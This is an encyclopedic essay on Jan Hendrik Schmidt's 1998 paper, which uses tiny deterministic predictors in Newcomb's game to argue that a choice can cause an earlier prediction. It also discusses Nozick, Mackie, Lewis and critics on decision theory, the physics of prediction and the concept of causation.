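# Jan Hendrik Schmidt's "Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation"

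## Newcomb's game and the 1970s debate over influencing the past

Jan Hendrik Schmidt's *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation* (1998) is a philosophy of science paper about whether a choice can influence an earlier event. Philosophers call such influence backward causation. Schmidt's test case is Newcomb's game, a puzzle about rational choice in which a player faces a predictor who has already acted on a forecast of the player's choice. Schmidt describes a world with ordinary deterministic physics in which creatures far smaller than atoms run the game, and argues that the player's choice influences what the creatures did a day earlier.

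William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, devised the game around 1960, and the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. Much of the debate in the 1970s and since has been about what the player can influence.

### The game and its two arguments

In Newcomb's game, a player faces two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1 million or nothing. The player may take both boxes (two-boxing) or only the second (one-boxing). Before the choice, a being with a superb record of predicting people has predicted what this player will do. It put $1 million in the second box if it predicted one-boxing, and left that box empty if it predicted two-boxing or that the player would choose at random, for instance by tossing a coin. The player knows all these rules. In Nozick's version, the being has never been wrong as far as the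 player knows, and the player believes that it is almost certainly right this time.

| | Million in second box | Second box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One argument weights each payoff by its probability given the player's choice. Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, calculates the expected payoffs for a predictor who is right nine times in ten. One-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000, so the player should take one box.

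This argument supports taking one box even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss, provided that the player values money in proportion to its amount. Let p be the probability that the prediction is right, whichever choice the player makes. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000p, and two-boxing is worth 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p), which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. The two are equal when 2,000,000p = 1,001,000, or p = 0.5005, so one-boxing is worth more if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

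The dominance argument does not depend on p. The being has already either put the million in the second box or left it empty. In either column of the table, two-boxing pays $1,000 more, so the player should take both boxes. Nozick strengthened this argument by imagining that a friend of the player can see into the second box through a transparent side. Whatever the friend sees, the friend must hope that the player takes both. Nozick also strengthened the case for one-boxing by supposing that everyone who reasoned by dominance got $1,000 and everyone who took one box got the million. A bystander could then sensibly bet at long odds that the next two-boxer will get only $1,000, and the two-boxer ought to offer the same bet.

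In 1974, Nozick wrote a guest piece that fills most of Martin Gardner's Scientific American column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. He argued that two-boxers expect to leave with $1,000 and do not hope to outwit the being. They think they could never have got the million, even by passing up the thousand. Of the first 148 readers who wrote in with a solution, 89 favoured one box, 37 favoured two, and 17 thought that the conditions of the game were impossible or that no such predictor could exist.

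### Correlation without influence

In 1969 Nozick formulated a rule that would block the dominance argument. Under this rule, dominance reasoning fails whenever the states of the world are not probabilistically independent of the act. The rule applies to Newcomb's game because the million is much more likely to be there if the player takes one box. Nozick then gave up the rule because of the following case.

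A man knows that his father was either S or T, but not which. Only S carried a gene for a painful disease that kills people in their mid-thirties. If S was the father, the son has the gene and will die of the disease. The gene also inclines people towards scholarly life. The son must now choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would somewhat prefer graduate school whether or not he is going to die young. If S is the father, Craig values graduate school at −20 and baseball at −25. If T is the father, the values are 100 and 95, so graduate school is five points better either way.

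If the son weighed the payoffs as the one-boxer does, and his choice were a 90% reliable sign of who his father was, graduate school would come out at −8 and baseball at 83. He would then take up baseball in order to have been born without the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree. The son's choice of career is evidence of who his father is, but it doesn't affect who his father is. On Nozick's view, then, the act's influence on the state disqualifies the dominance argument, but correlation alone does not. Decision theorists later built rival theories on this distinction. In evidential decision theory, an agent weighs options by how good the news of choosing them would be, while in causal decision theory, the agent weighs them by what they would bring about.

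The example of the son proves less about the boxes than it first seems to. Nozick conceded in 1969 that it is not fully satisfactory, because a son who prefers the academic life already has evidence of the gene before he chooses, so picking baseball brings no further good news. Someone who goes by evidence alone could therefore also recommend graduate school. In 1974 Nozick added that a hard case can't be settled just by producing an easy one that resembles it, since whatever makes one hard and the other easy might also be a reason to decide them differently. The example does show that a strong correlation can be irrelevant to a choice, but whether it is irrelevant in Newcomb's game depends on how the being manages to be right.

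Nozick considered a variant in which the being makes its prediction, the player chooses, and someone then puts the money in the box according to the prediction. The case for taking both boxes is as good as before, even though the state of the box is not yet settled when the player chooses.

### A predictor who sees the choice

Nozick allowed one exception to two-boxing. If the player believes that the predictor looks into the future and "in some sense, sees what you are doing", so that it is no more likely to be wrong than a bystander who watches the player open a box, Nozick wrote that there is no problem and the player should take only the second box. The predictor's report then depends on the player's act, as any eyewitness's report does, so the player can no longer treat the columns of the table as fixed when choosing between the rows.

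Commentators often describe the exception as a matter of certainty. According to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, Nozick defends taking one box if the predictor is infallible and two boxes otherwise. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, hold that Nozick ruled out backward causation by asking only for high accuracy. The passage about seeing does not fit either description well. Bystanders make mistakes, so a predictor who is only as good as a bystander is fallible, and Nozick still says to take one box. The exception depends on the predictor's method. An infallible predictor need not look into the future, since it might work everything out from the present state of the player's brain. In a footnote to the 1969 paper, Nozick sets backward influence aside but remarks that it may be the only basis on which refusing the dominance principle is defensible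 in some situations. He therefore leaves the possibility of backward influence open, whatever the predictor's accuracy.

Newcomb thought that backward causation faced a special difficulty. In his example, the predictor writes down a prime number if it foresees one-boxing and a composite number if it doesn't, and the million depends on the number being prime. Newcomb objected that a player's choice can't make a number prime. Nozick replied, in Gardner's column, that the choice would only need to affect which number the predictor wrote down, not whether that number was prime.

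Craig, a philosopher of religion, goes further and denies that the exception needs any causation. If the predictor is God, who knows all truths, then the choice makes a statement about the future true, and God knows that statement. Truth links the choice to God's belief, without backward causation. This account may work for an omniscient being, but a physical predictor has to get its information from somewhere, so the question of causes arises again.

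### How the seer might do it

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Mackie took up the question of method in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* (1977). He called the being "the seer" and cut the prize to $10,000, reasoning that nearly everyone could make good use of that sum, whereas a million might be a curse. The smaller prize raises the break-even accuracy from 50.05% to 55%. Mackie drew the possible versions of the game as diagrams. According to the encyclopedia article, white squares stand for events still open to the player's deliberation, black squares for events that are not, and arrows for causal connections. A case for taking one box needs a chain of arrows from an open choice to the money.

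Some versions of the game have such a causal chain. The seer might always put the money in the box, then remove it through a hidden trapdoor if the player reaches for both boxes. The game might run over many rounds, with the seer learning from each one, so that taking both boxes in one round loses the player money in later rounds. Or there might be real backward causation. In that version, as Craig describes it, the choice causes the earlier prediction, which determines what goes into the box. Taking one box is reasonable in all these games because taking both would lose the player the large prize.

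In other versions the player can influence only the evidence the seer uses. A player who can still shape their own character before the seer examines it should become someone who takes one box. If the seer can be fooled, Mackie more cynically recommended appearing to be a one-boxer, perhaps even starting out intending to take one box, and then switching to taking both at the last minute.

Other versions leave the player nothing to decide. The seer might be a hypnotist who makes each player choose whatever fits the box as already filled. Taking both boxes would then pay better if the player were free to do it. Or the seer might have an infallible psychological theory, so that the player's character fixes the choice and advice about what is reasonable comes too late to change it. Finally, the seer's record might be due to luck, or might rest on hypnosis that some players can resist or a psychological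 theory that some can defeat. The player should then take both boxes, though few who do so will find the large prize.

The paradox needs an open choice, a prediction already made, no causal route from the choice back to the prediction, and a success rate that the player can rely on in the current round. None of the versions supplies all four. This seems to be why Mackie concluded that the situation "in its intended interpretation" is of a kind that "simply cannot occur". *Against Newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) still defends this verdict, using it as the epigraph to an argument that Newcomb's problem never happens and that anyone who believes they are in it should think again.

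The weakest step in this argument by elimination is its rejection of infallible psychology. A choice that follows from someone's character may still be open to deliberation, because deliberating may be how the character produces the choice. Nozick made a similar point about belief in 1974, saying that the causes of a belief might "go through" reasons and work only to the extent that the reasons are good. If the same holds for choices, a predictor could foresee a decision by foreseeing the reasoning behind it, and the player would still have reasoning to do.

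### Holding the past fixed

David Lewis, a philosopher at Princeton, shared Mackie's view that only causal dependence counts, but he thought Newcomb's game was common in everyday life. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, imagines two separated prisoners. Each may take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other leaves the $1,000. If the two think alike, each one's choice is evidence of the other's, so the partner serves as the predictor and no superhuman one is needed. The two ways of reasoning lead to different choices once the average estimated reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. For $1,000 and $1 million, this threshold is the same 0.5005 as before, so the prisoners need not think very much alike.

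This answers the complaint that the puzzle is too outlandish to teach anyone anything. It doesn't quite answer Mackie, who could treat the prisoners as a case of fallible psychology and advise each to take the thousand. Lewis gives the same advice. He disagrees with one-boxers about whether the advice should change as the predictor improves, and says it should not, however reliable the process. The condition that matters to him is that the million is "causally independent of what I do now". Making the prediction early is one good way to ensure this, but a prediction made during or after the choice would work just as well if the player could not affect it. Lewis adds in a footnote that an early prediction may not guarantee this independence, and cites his own paper on time travel.

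Lewis argues for taking the thousand because the player would get the million or not *regardless*. This is a counterfactual, a claim about how things would be if the player acted otherwise, and evaluating it requires a rule for what stays the same when one imagines the other act. Lewis (1979) supplies the rule in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*. He considers a case in which Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, one answer is that Jack would refuse because he is angry. But Jim is too proud to ask after such a quarrel, so another answer is that if he did ask, there would have been no quarrel and Jack would help. The second answer reasons from a different present back to a different past. Lewis calls a statement that depends on this kind of reasoning, such as "if Jim asked today, there would have been no quarrel yesterday",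 a backtracking counterfactual.

Both answers can be right in different contexts because counterfactuals are vague. By default, though, people hold the past fixed, and Lewis reserves the word "cause" for dependence on that standard reading. The simplest version of his analysis keeps the actual past until shortly before the supposed act, allows a brief transition in which the act can come about, and then lets events follow the actual laws. If those laws are deterministic, the transition must break them. Lewis defines deterministic laws as laws under which any two worlds that obey them perfectly are alike at all times or at none, so a world that shares our past but later differs from ours cannot obey our laws perfectly. Lewis accepts this violation so that the past can be held fixed.

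In Newcomb's game, the standard reading holds the prediction fixed, so a player who took only one box would have been $1,000 better off taking both. The philosopher Terence Horgan replied that backtracking is appropriate in exactly this sort of context.

Lewis allowed that the past might depend on the present in some possible cases. He objected that his own simplest analysis left no room for such cases, and he named time travel, precognition, and tachyons (hypothetical faster-than-light particles) as candidates. He wrote that such things should not be declared impossible in advance. On his account, an act would influence the past in the same sense that acts influence the future, which is that things would have been different without it. This does not require making the past first one way and then another, which is impossible for both the past and the future.

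### The opening for Schmidt

Nozick, Mackie and Lewis all let the verdict turn on influence, so a player whose choice really did affect the prediction would have nothing left to puzzle over. The philosopher Huw Price told the New Statesman (2025) that "everyone agrees" on taking one box if the player can affect the predictor's earlier act. What the debate lacked was a believable predictor of that kind. James Cargile had dismissed the game in 1975 as "incredible", and Schmidt quotes the word beside Mackie's "simply cannot occur" as the two opinions to refute. (Schmidt places Mackie's phrase on page 233, which must be a slip: in the contents list of the Canadian Journal of Philosophy the article starts on page 213 and the next one on page 227.)

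The game also raised physical doubts. George Fredericks, a physicist at the University of Texas, wrote to Gardner that the being would have to know about every light signal that would reach the player's eyes before the choice, and so would need to collect information faster than light. Anyone who wanted to show that the game is possible therefore had to account for the player's surroundings as well as the player's brain.

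Nozick's exception does not help much with a predictor that meets such demands by measurement and calculation. A being that computes the choice from the positions of particles isn't looking into the future, and causation appears to run forward from an earlier state of the world to the prediction and, separately, to the choice. The son's career and disease share a common source in the same way. To find backward causation here, someone would have to argue that the direction of causation is less obvious than it looks. Nozick had touched on this idea in 1974, when some of Gardner's readers suggested that a working Newcomb game might force people to revise their belief that causes cannot follow their effects. He replied that it would be useful to say exactly how one could discover which way in time causality runs. He asked whether some conditions that always precede certain decisions might be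 effects of those decisions rather than causes. In his story of the tiny predictors, Schmidt tries to describe a world in which the answer would be yes.

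## Schmidt's tiny predictors and whether the physics works

Schmidt starts from a story by the philosopher Michael Dummett. A tribe's young men travel for two days to hunt lions, hunt for two days and take two days to return. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, although the hunt ends after four. He won't know how the men behaved until they come home, and in his experience they turn out to have been brave whenever he danced. Schmidt calls this kind of backward causation "magical" because nobody can say how the dancing would work.

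Schmidt wanted a physically plausible case without tachyons or closed time-like curves, which are paths through space and time that lead back to their own starting point. Either might let someone send a message into the past and so create a grandfather paradox, in which a person prevents their own birth. In his world, no signal travels backwards in time, particles move by deterministic laws, and the only strange thing is how small the predictors are.

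### The story

On their birthday, a philosopher finds two open boxes on the kitchen table. The first holds a cheque for £1,000 and the second looks empty. A note explains that the second box contains a cheque too small to see, for either £0 or £1,000,000, which a bank will exchange for an ordinary one. The philosopher keeps the second box either way and decides only whether to take the £1,000 cheque within one minute of reading the note or leave it for the senders to burn. The senders, who describe themselves as infallible, wrote £1,000,000 on the tiny cheque if they foresaw that the philosopher would leave the £1,000, and £0 otherwise.

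The philosopher suspects a younger sister of playing a joke, takes the £1,000, and gets nothing for the other box. Over the following months, thousands of people report the same game. Everyone who left the £1,000 received £1 million, and everyone who took it got a cheque for £0 for the other box. The senders, who sign themselves "the dwarfs", also write to physicists and suggest experiments, which succeed. They explain that human bodies are made of particles they call gigantions, and that they themselves are made of far smaller particles called tinions. By the philosopher's next birthday, no reasonable person would doubt that the dwarfs exist.

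The dwarfs' size makes the prediction possible. They can measure a gigantion much as astronomers measure a planet, and their central computer has recorded the motion of every gigantion on Earth for decades. The cheque is also too small for humans to detect, because it consists only of tinions and human instruments detect only gigantions. Schmidt left both boxes open to show that the player can look into the second box for as long as they like without learning whether it holds the cheque.

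The dwarfs affect the human world by nudging gigantions slightly and waiting for the effects to grow. Enough careful nudges can set off nuclear reactions that turn air into paper, which is how the dwarfs make their notes, boxes and full-sized cheques.

On the second birthday the philosopher, who now believes all this, stares at the boxes until time runs out and the £1,000 cheque bursts into flames. The bank pays out a million. The ending is slightly awkward for a story about choice, because leaving the cheque only requires doing nothing, and the philosopher never quite decides to leave it.

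### Twenty-four hours and one minute

The dwarfs can foresee human-scale events up to 24 hours ahead, beyond which their forecasts become too blurred. Their nudges take at least 24 hours and one minute to produce an effect a human could notice. The game goes as follows, where B is the moment the player's minute runs out.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| B − 24 hours | The dwarfs foresee the choice and write the tiny cheque. If the player is going to leave the £1,000, they also start the nudges that will burn it. |
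| B − 1 minute | The player finishes reading the note. |
| B | The choice is final. |
| B + 1 minute | The £1,000 cheque starts to burn. The dwarfs could not have revealed their prediction any earlier than this. |

The note on the table can't reveal the prediction either. The player has read it by B − 1 minute, so the dwarfs must have started making it by B − 24 hours − 2 minutes, before they knew what the player would do. The same is true of their letter advising the philosopher to leave the £1,000. They write that they don't yet know the decision, and that advice would be futile once they knew it.

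The bank procedure fits these limits if the dwarfs foresee the customer's visit. They ask bankers to put each apparently empty box in a "detection room" for five minutes, during which an ordinary cheque replaces the tiny one. Schmidt doesn't explain the wait, which is far shorter than a day, but the same arithmetic accounts for it. Suppose the player chooses at 8:00 on Tuesday and the box enters the room at 10:00. The dwarfs write the tiny cheque at 8:00 on Monday. At 10:00 on Monday they can foresee the box entering the room, and if they start nudging by 10:04, the paper cheque appears by 10:05 on Tuesday. They need a wait of just over one minute, so five minutes gives them four to prepare.

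### Why the player cannot cheat

Schmidt counts three kinds of causal influence in this world, if we accept his view that the player's choice influences the prediction. Ordinary influences stay on one scale, human or dwarf, and run forward in time. Influences from the human scale to the dwarf scale pass through a prediction and reach back at most 24 hours. Influences from the dwarf scale to the human scale pass through the nudging of gigantions and reach forward at least 24 hours and one minute.

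A causal loop would need a chain of influences that returns to the event it started from. But each round trip from the human scale to the dwarf scale ends at least one minute after it began, and ordinary influences along the way can only add to that. So no chain can form a loop, and nobody can use the dwarfs to prevent their own birth. The exact figures don't matter as long as the dwarfs' delay in acting is longer than their foresight.

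This also answers the best-known objection to backward causation, the bilking argument, which Max Black published in 1956. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001), the argument is that if a later event is supposed to cause an earlier one, someone could wait for the earlier event and then prevent the later one, which would show that the later event wasn't the cause. In Newcomb's game, a cheat would find out that the million is there and then take the £1,000 as well. The philosopher George Schlesinger imagined a "perfect judge" who looks into the boxes and could tell the player what to do, and the philosopher in the story asks the dwarfs about such an observer. They say they know of none. They admit that a player who learned the amount in time would take everything, but they can't get the news to the player before B + 1 minute.

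Defenders of backward causation sometimes reply to Black that attempts at bilking would fail, but they then need to explain why every attempt fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty about people who try to kill their younger selves. A shaking hand may explain one failure, but not why all such attempts fail. Schmidt has a general explanation for the failure of bilking, which is that the information needed to cheat always arrives too late.

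The delay also protects the dwarfs from a problem about prediction unrelated to backward causation. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a box that flashes red if it is given the prediction that it will flash green, and green if it is given the prediction that it will flash red. A simple deterministic program can do this. A predictor who has to reveal its prediction to the box will be wrong however much it knows and however fast it calculates, because the prediction is one of the causes of what the box does. A stubborn person could behave in the same way. *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos 2024) disputes that such cases make a deterministic universe fundamentally unpredictable. The dwarfs illustrate why one might doubt it, since they can predict a stubborn player because the player never hears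 the prediction.

Ismael also mentions a version by Michael Scriven in which the device isn't given the prediction but computes it from the same data and then does the opposite. The player can't do this either, because human measurements are far too coarse.

Human measurements might improve, however. The dwarfs tell physicists that tinions are the next particles to discover, although finding them will take a long time. A laboratory that could detect tinions within a few hours could read the tiny cheque and tell the player. This fast influence from the dwarf scale to the human scale would make a loop possible. Schmidt claims only that the three known kinds of influence cannot form loops, and he allows that others may exist. To rule this one out, the laws of his world would have to prevent humans from ever building such a detector.

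### What the dwarfs must be able to do

In an appendix, Schmidt lists four requirements for the story to be physically possible:

1. The dwarfs' observations are accurate and comprehensive enough to predict the player's action 24 hours ahead.
2. The dwarfs can calculate the prediction quickly, or look it up in a book of answers that they prepared in advance.
3. Their influence on gigantions is too weak to upset their own predictions for the next 24 hours.
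4. Their influence is nevertheless strong enough to produce human-scale effects eventually, such as burning a cheque.

As a fallback for the calculation, Schmidt suggests that the dwarfs could prepare answers for just a few possible situations and play the game only when one of those situations comes up. He also admits that he hasn't finished proving that all four requirements can hold together. Nobody has described a species of dwarfs that meets them under, say, Newton's laws, and he says such a construction "remains to be given".

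Determinism alone doesn't guarantee that the dwarfs can predict anything. In a deterministic world, each exact state has only one possible future, but a finite observer never knows the exact state. In chaotic systems, small errors in the starting data grow exponentially. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* concludes that chaos may prevent any reasonable finite agent inside the world from predicting even one well-defined part of it for a limited time.

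As a rough estimate shows, tracking air molecules for 24 hours would take extreme precision. A molecule of air at ordinary pressure collides with others several billion times a second, or hundreds of trillions of times a day. If each collision multiplied an error by only ten, the dwarfs would need to know each molecule's starting position to hundreds of trillions of digits. No law of classical physics forbids that, since classical space has no smallest length, but beings "many orders of magnitude" smaller than us would not be nearly small enough. Predicting whether someone will pick up a cheque may take much less detail, but making a cheque out of air would require this kind of precision.

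The nudges raise a further problem, which Schmidt doesn't discuss. To produce a legible note, the dwarfs have to know which nudges will lead to it. But the note appears at least 24 hours and one minute after the nudges, and the dwarfs' forecasts lose the necessary detail after 24 hours, so they cannot foresee any event that they can still change. If small differences all grow at the same rate, a nudge that takes longer than a measurement error to reach a noticeable size must have started out smaller than the error. The dwarfs would then be steering particles by amounts too small for them to measure. Schmidt says in a footnote that his conclusions would survive if the nudges took longer to work, but a longer delay would make this problem worse.

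The obvious repair is to give the dwarfs more foresight, so that they can see the results of their nudges. They could then also tell the player their prediction in time for the player to act on it. The game would still work if they chose to keep quiet, as Newcomb's predictor does. But the proof that loops are impossible would fail, because it requires the delay to be longer than the foresight.

### Data from far away

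The main published objection concerns the dwarfs' data. *Backward Causation, Isolation and the Pursuit of Justice* (Ćirković and Cvetićanin, 2001) questions Schmidt's comparison between predicting a person and predicting the planets. Astronomers can predict the planets because the solar system is well isolated. Other stars are at least 10,000 times further away than the planets are from one another, and gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so astronomers can ignore them. A person isn't isolated in this way. The player eats a dinner that a cook prepared, then spends the night in contact with a bed, and each of these has its own history.

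The bed and the cook aren't much of a problem, since the dwarfs track every gigantion on Earth. Influences from further away are harder. In Newtonian physics gravity acts instantly at any distance, so Ćirković and Cvetićanin argue that the dwarfs would need data on the entire universe, which may be infinite. If no influence travels faster than light, only what lies within 24 light-hours of the player can matter over 24 hours. That is a sphere with a radius of about 26 billion kilometres, several times the distance to Pluto. But data from the edge of the sphere take 24 hours to arrive, so the dwarfs can't have complete data in time to predict the player's choice.

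Suppose a distant star flares up and its light will reach the player's window an hour before the choice. When the dwarfs make their prediction, that light is still 23 light-hours away. Dwarfs stationed out there could see it, but their message would reach Earth no sooner than the light. Ismael makes the general point that in special relativity, nothing in the causal past of one moment is enough to fix an event at a later moment, however short the gap. The dwarfs' decades of records don't help, because the missing information has never been near Earth. *Classical uncertainty in predicting the future* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that this limit does not apply to past events, for which the data have had time to arrive.

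Schmidt has a possible answer. He says he has proved, in a companion paper on predicting particle trajectories, that under "physically reasonable conditions" an observer in a Newtonian world of point particles can predict any event to any required accuracy from sufficiently accurate local measurements. For point particles with electromagnetic forces in special relativity, he claims only to have made this plausible. If he is right, the dwarfs don't need to wait for distant data because their surroundings already contain the information.

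This is less absurd than it sounds, because in Newtonian gravity every particle pulls on every other, so a distant star slightly affects the motion of everything near the player. Newton showed that a perfectly uniform hollow shell exerts no net pull on anything inside it, so people inside could not detect the shell by its gravity, even if it was about to collapse on them. But a shell made of separate point particles is never perfectly uniform, and a precise enough measurement would detect the unevenness.

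Chen and Fritz (2025), in *Hyperdeterminism*, describe a mathematical assumption that would have the same effect in general, namely that physical fields are analytic functions. Physicists often model fields this way. Near any point, an analytic function equals a power series whose coefficients come from its derivatives at that point. If two analytic functions on a connected domain agree on any small region, they agree everywhere. In a world with analytic fields, the exact state of any small region of space and time would therefore fix the state of the whole universe. Chen and Fritz find neither a serious objection to this picture nor a decisive reason to believe it.

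Even then, the dwarfs' data would have to be accurate enough. Chen and Fritz point out that analytic functions can approximate less regular ones arbitrarily closely, so two analytic worlds can match almost perfectly near the player and still differ greatly elsewhere. Although exact local data would determine everything, data with even a tiny error might determine nothing about the approaching starlight. Schmidt's claim about sufficiently accurate data therefore needs further limits on what the universe may contain. His "physically reasonable conditions", which the article doesn't list, would have to supply those limits. They would also have to exclude some odd solutions of Newton's equations in which objects that are absent from the earlier data rush in from infinitely far away in a finite time.

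If this claim holds in a relativistic world, the objection from light speed fails. If it doesn't, dwarfs in such a world can't be infallible, because something unforeseen could always arrive during the last 24 hours. They might still be right almost every time, since an unexpected flash in the sky would rarely change whether someone takes £1,000. That would be enough for Newcomb's game, which requires only a reliable predictor, but Schmidt relies on a strict correlation between the choice and the cheque.

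### Quantum theory

Schmidt concedes that the actual world may not be deterministic, since physicists usually interpret quantum theory as involving chance. He appeals to the de Broglie–Bohm theory, an interpretation in which particles always have definite positions and a wave guides them by deterministic laws. He therefore argues that determinism "remains unrefuted" and that his story is still physically possible.

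The theory gives him determinism but not accurate measurement. It matches the predictions of ordinary quantum theory by assuming that particle positions follow a statistical rule set by the wave. Observers whose bodies and instruments obey the same rule can't learn a particle's position more precisely than the wave allows without disturbing the wave and changing how the particle will move. So the uncertainty principle limits what they can know, even though every particle has an exact position.

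To escape this limit, the dwarfs would have to be made of matter that breaks the statistical rule, however small they were. The theory's equations allow such matter, but nobody has found any, and it could in principle carry signals faster than light, which Schmidt hoped to avoid by doing without tachyons. The theory also brings back the problem of isolation. The motion of a particle in the player's brain can depend on where distant particles are at that same moment, so the dwarfs would again have to know about more than the player's surroundings. *A new indeterminacy based quantum theory* cites the theory as an example of an approach in tension with relativity, because it favours one frame of reference or leads to action at a distance.

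## Schmidt's argument that the choice causes the prediction

If the physics works, the dwarfs can make a prediction on Monday that matches the player's choice on Tuesday. That match doesn't show that the choice influences the prediction, because an earlier state of the world might lead to both. Schmidt accepts that his story involves no backward causation in some senses of the term, but he argues that it does in the sense that matters to people who play the game.

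### What people would say

Schmidt treats causation as a concept in human language, a practical tool for understanding how the events in our lives relate to one another. He offers no general theory of it, because he thinks every existing one faces serious objections. Instead, he asks which causal account people would find most natural if they had lived through the dwarfs' arrival. He tells a story and asks readers to imagine being the player, because a philosophical proof that people *should* have a certain intuition wouldn't show that they *would* have it. If they would leave the £1,000 so that the dwarfs will have written £1 million, he takes this as a strong sign that they would believe they could affect the past.

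That test is weaker than it looks, because someone might leave the £1,000 without any view about what causes what. An evidential decision theorist, for example, would leave it because everyone who left it got rich.

Schmidt models his argument on Dummett's chief, who goes on dancing after the lion hunt is over. The chief feels that the men's bravery is partly up to him, because it has matched his dancing in the past and he feels free to dance or not. He doesn't care about the mechanism. In Dummett's test, which the blog post *The story of the dancing chief* (2018) describes, observers report that the men were cowards, and someone then challenges the chief to dance. If he dances, he weakens the correlation he relied on. If he tries and finds that he can't, he has reason to doubt that the dancing causes the bravery, since the men's behaviour now seems to control whether he dances. Nobody can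 test the player this way, because news of the tiny cheque arrives too late.

Dummett would probably have disliked Schmidt's appeal to language. Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, quote his remark about a person who wonders whether to do something so that an earlier event should have happened. Dummett said it is "a cheat to fob him off" with explanations of how we use the word "cause", because the person wants to know whether there is any sense in doing it. He was criticizing people who rule out backward causation by definition, but the remark applies equally to someone who argues for it by predicting how people will talk.

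### Seven marks of causation

Schmidt lists seven features people associate with causes and asks whether the player's choice has them. He finds that counterfactual dependence, entailment and explanation give no clear answer.

To test for counterfactual dependence, Schmidt considers the statement that if the player had taken the £1,000, the dwarfs wouldn't have written the million. He expects Lewis to deny this and thinks Dummett might accept it, so he drops the matter. Lewis's denial would be weak evidence against backward causation, because Lewis's standard method of evaluating counterfactuals holds the past fixed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, no case of backward causation could pass that test.

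Still, this is an odd statement to drop, because the players' disagreement is largely about it. Two-boxers think that someone who left the £1,000 would have been £1,000 richer for taking it, while one-boxers can answer that taking it would have lost that person a million. The philosopher John Martin Fischer argued that two-boxers could grant that the prediction would have been different and still take both boxes. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, argues that this doesn't work. If Carlson is right, Schmidt has set aside the statement that would have settled how to play the game.

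Entailment comes from another of Mackie's theories, in which a cause is typically a necessary part of some set of conditions that together guarantee the effect. A short circuit causes a fire in this sense if it completes a set that includes dry wood and oxygen. If the dwarfs are infallible, leaving the £1,000 helps guarantee that they wrote the million. But their writing the million also helps guarantee that the player leaves the £1,000, so we can't tell from entailment which is the cause. Explanation leaves a similar choice, because one can explain both the cheque and the decision by an earlier arrangement of particles, or start from the decision and use it to explain the cheque.

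Schmidt lists two objections to backward causation. One is that it lacks a familiar mechanism. Most known causes work through a continuous chain of matter or energy, but no matter or energy travels from the kitchen table to the previous day. Schmidt replies that philosophers don't agree that causation requires such a chain, and he cites the chief's dancing as an example without one. That example gives him little support, because people dispute whether the dancing causes anything.

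The other objection concerns common causes. When an earlier event causes two later ones, people usually deny that one of the two causes the other. Schmidt answers that in a deterministic world this rule would eliminate all causation. The state of the whole universe at any earlier time causes everything that follows, so any two events have a common cause, including a push and the fall it produces.

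This defeats the rule as he states it, but a critic can revise it to say that a common cause rules out causation between two events only if it reaches each of them separately. Yesterday's state of the world led to the flame through someone striking a match, so the revised rule lets the striking cause the flame. That state led to the dwarfs' cheque through their measurements and their computer, without passing through the player's decision, so the rule still counts against Schmidt. He could object that tracing the routes in this way already assumes that causes run forwards. But the dwarfs' method supports the critic, because they work entirely from data about particles before the choice.

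### Is the choice a means?

The two remaining marks support backward causation. One is that the player leaves the £1,000 as a means of getting the dwarfs to have written the million. Schmidt says that under ordinary circumstances a means to an end is always among its causes.

But "means" can describe either what someone does for a purpose or what actually achieves it. A football fan may wear lucky socks to help the team win, but the socks don't affect the match. If Schmidt is talking about the player's purpose, it doesn't follow that the choice is a cause. If he is saying that leaving the £1,000 is a way of getting the million written, two-boxers will deny it, and he has assumed what he set out to prove.

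Dummett gives Schmidt less support than one might expect. In a 1964 passage that Price quotes in *The practical arrow*, Dummett wrote that if one event causes another, it must make sense to bring about the first so that the second should occur. Schmidt needs the converse, that if it makes sense to bring about one event so that another should occur, the first causes the second. Price and Liu describe two ways to explain the link between causes and means. Perhaps an act is a rational means because it is a cause, or perhaps we call it a cause because it is a rational means. Price favours the second explanation, and Schmidt needs something like it but doesn't argue for it.

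He does have better evidence than the football fan. Price and Liu compare Newcomb's game with a case in which a gene both inclines people to smoke and causes cancer. People who give up smoking to lower their risk of cancer have the gene as often as smokers do, so quitting doesn't lower the risk. But people who leave the dwarfs' £1,000 to get the million always get it. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, whom Price also quotes, thought that our present choices can be evidence about the past for other people, but not for us while we are choosing. This is false in the dwarfs' world, because the player knows that the choice and the cheque will match. The correlation holds even when players act on it, which is the best reason to call the choice a means of getting the million. A two-boxer can still reply that each winner could have had £1,000 more.

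### The killer robots

The last mark is responsibility. Schmidt says that people hold someone responsible for an event correlated with their action if and only if the action caused the event and they knew, or should have known, that it would. To apply this rule, he changes the game so that tiny robots make the prediction. They kill a dwarf if they foresee that the player will take the £1,000, and otherwise they do nothing. The player knows this, and everyone knows that the robots are reliable. A greedy player takes the money anyway.

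At the trial, the defence lawyer argues that the player's genes, upbringing and circumstances led inevitably to the act, which was only a symptom of things outside the player's control. The prosecutor replies that the player would be innocent if someone had forced the player's hand onto the cheque, but that the player saw no such force, considered both options and chose the money. The court finds that the player knowingly caused a killing in the past and passes a life sentence, and it doesn't let the robots' programmer go free either.

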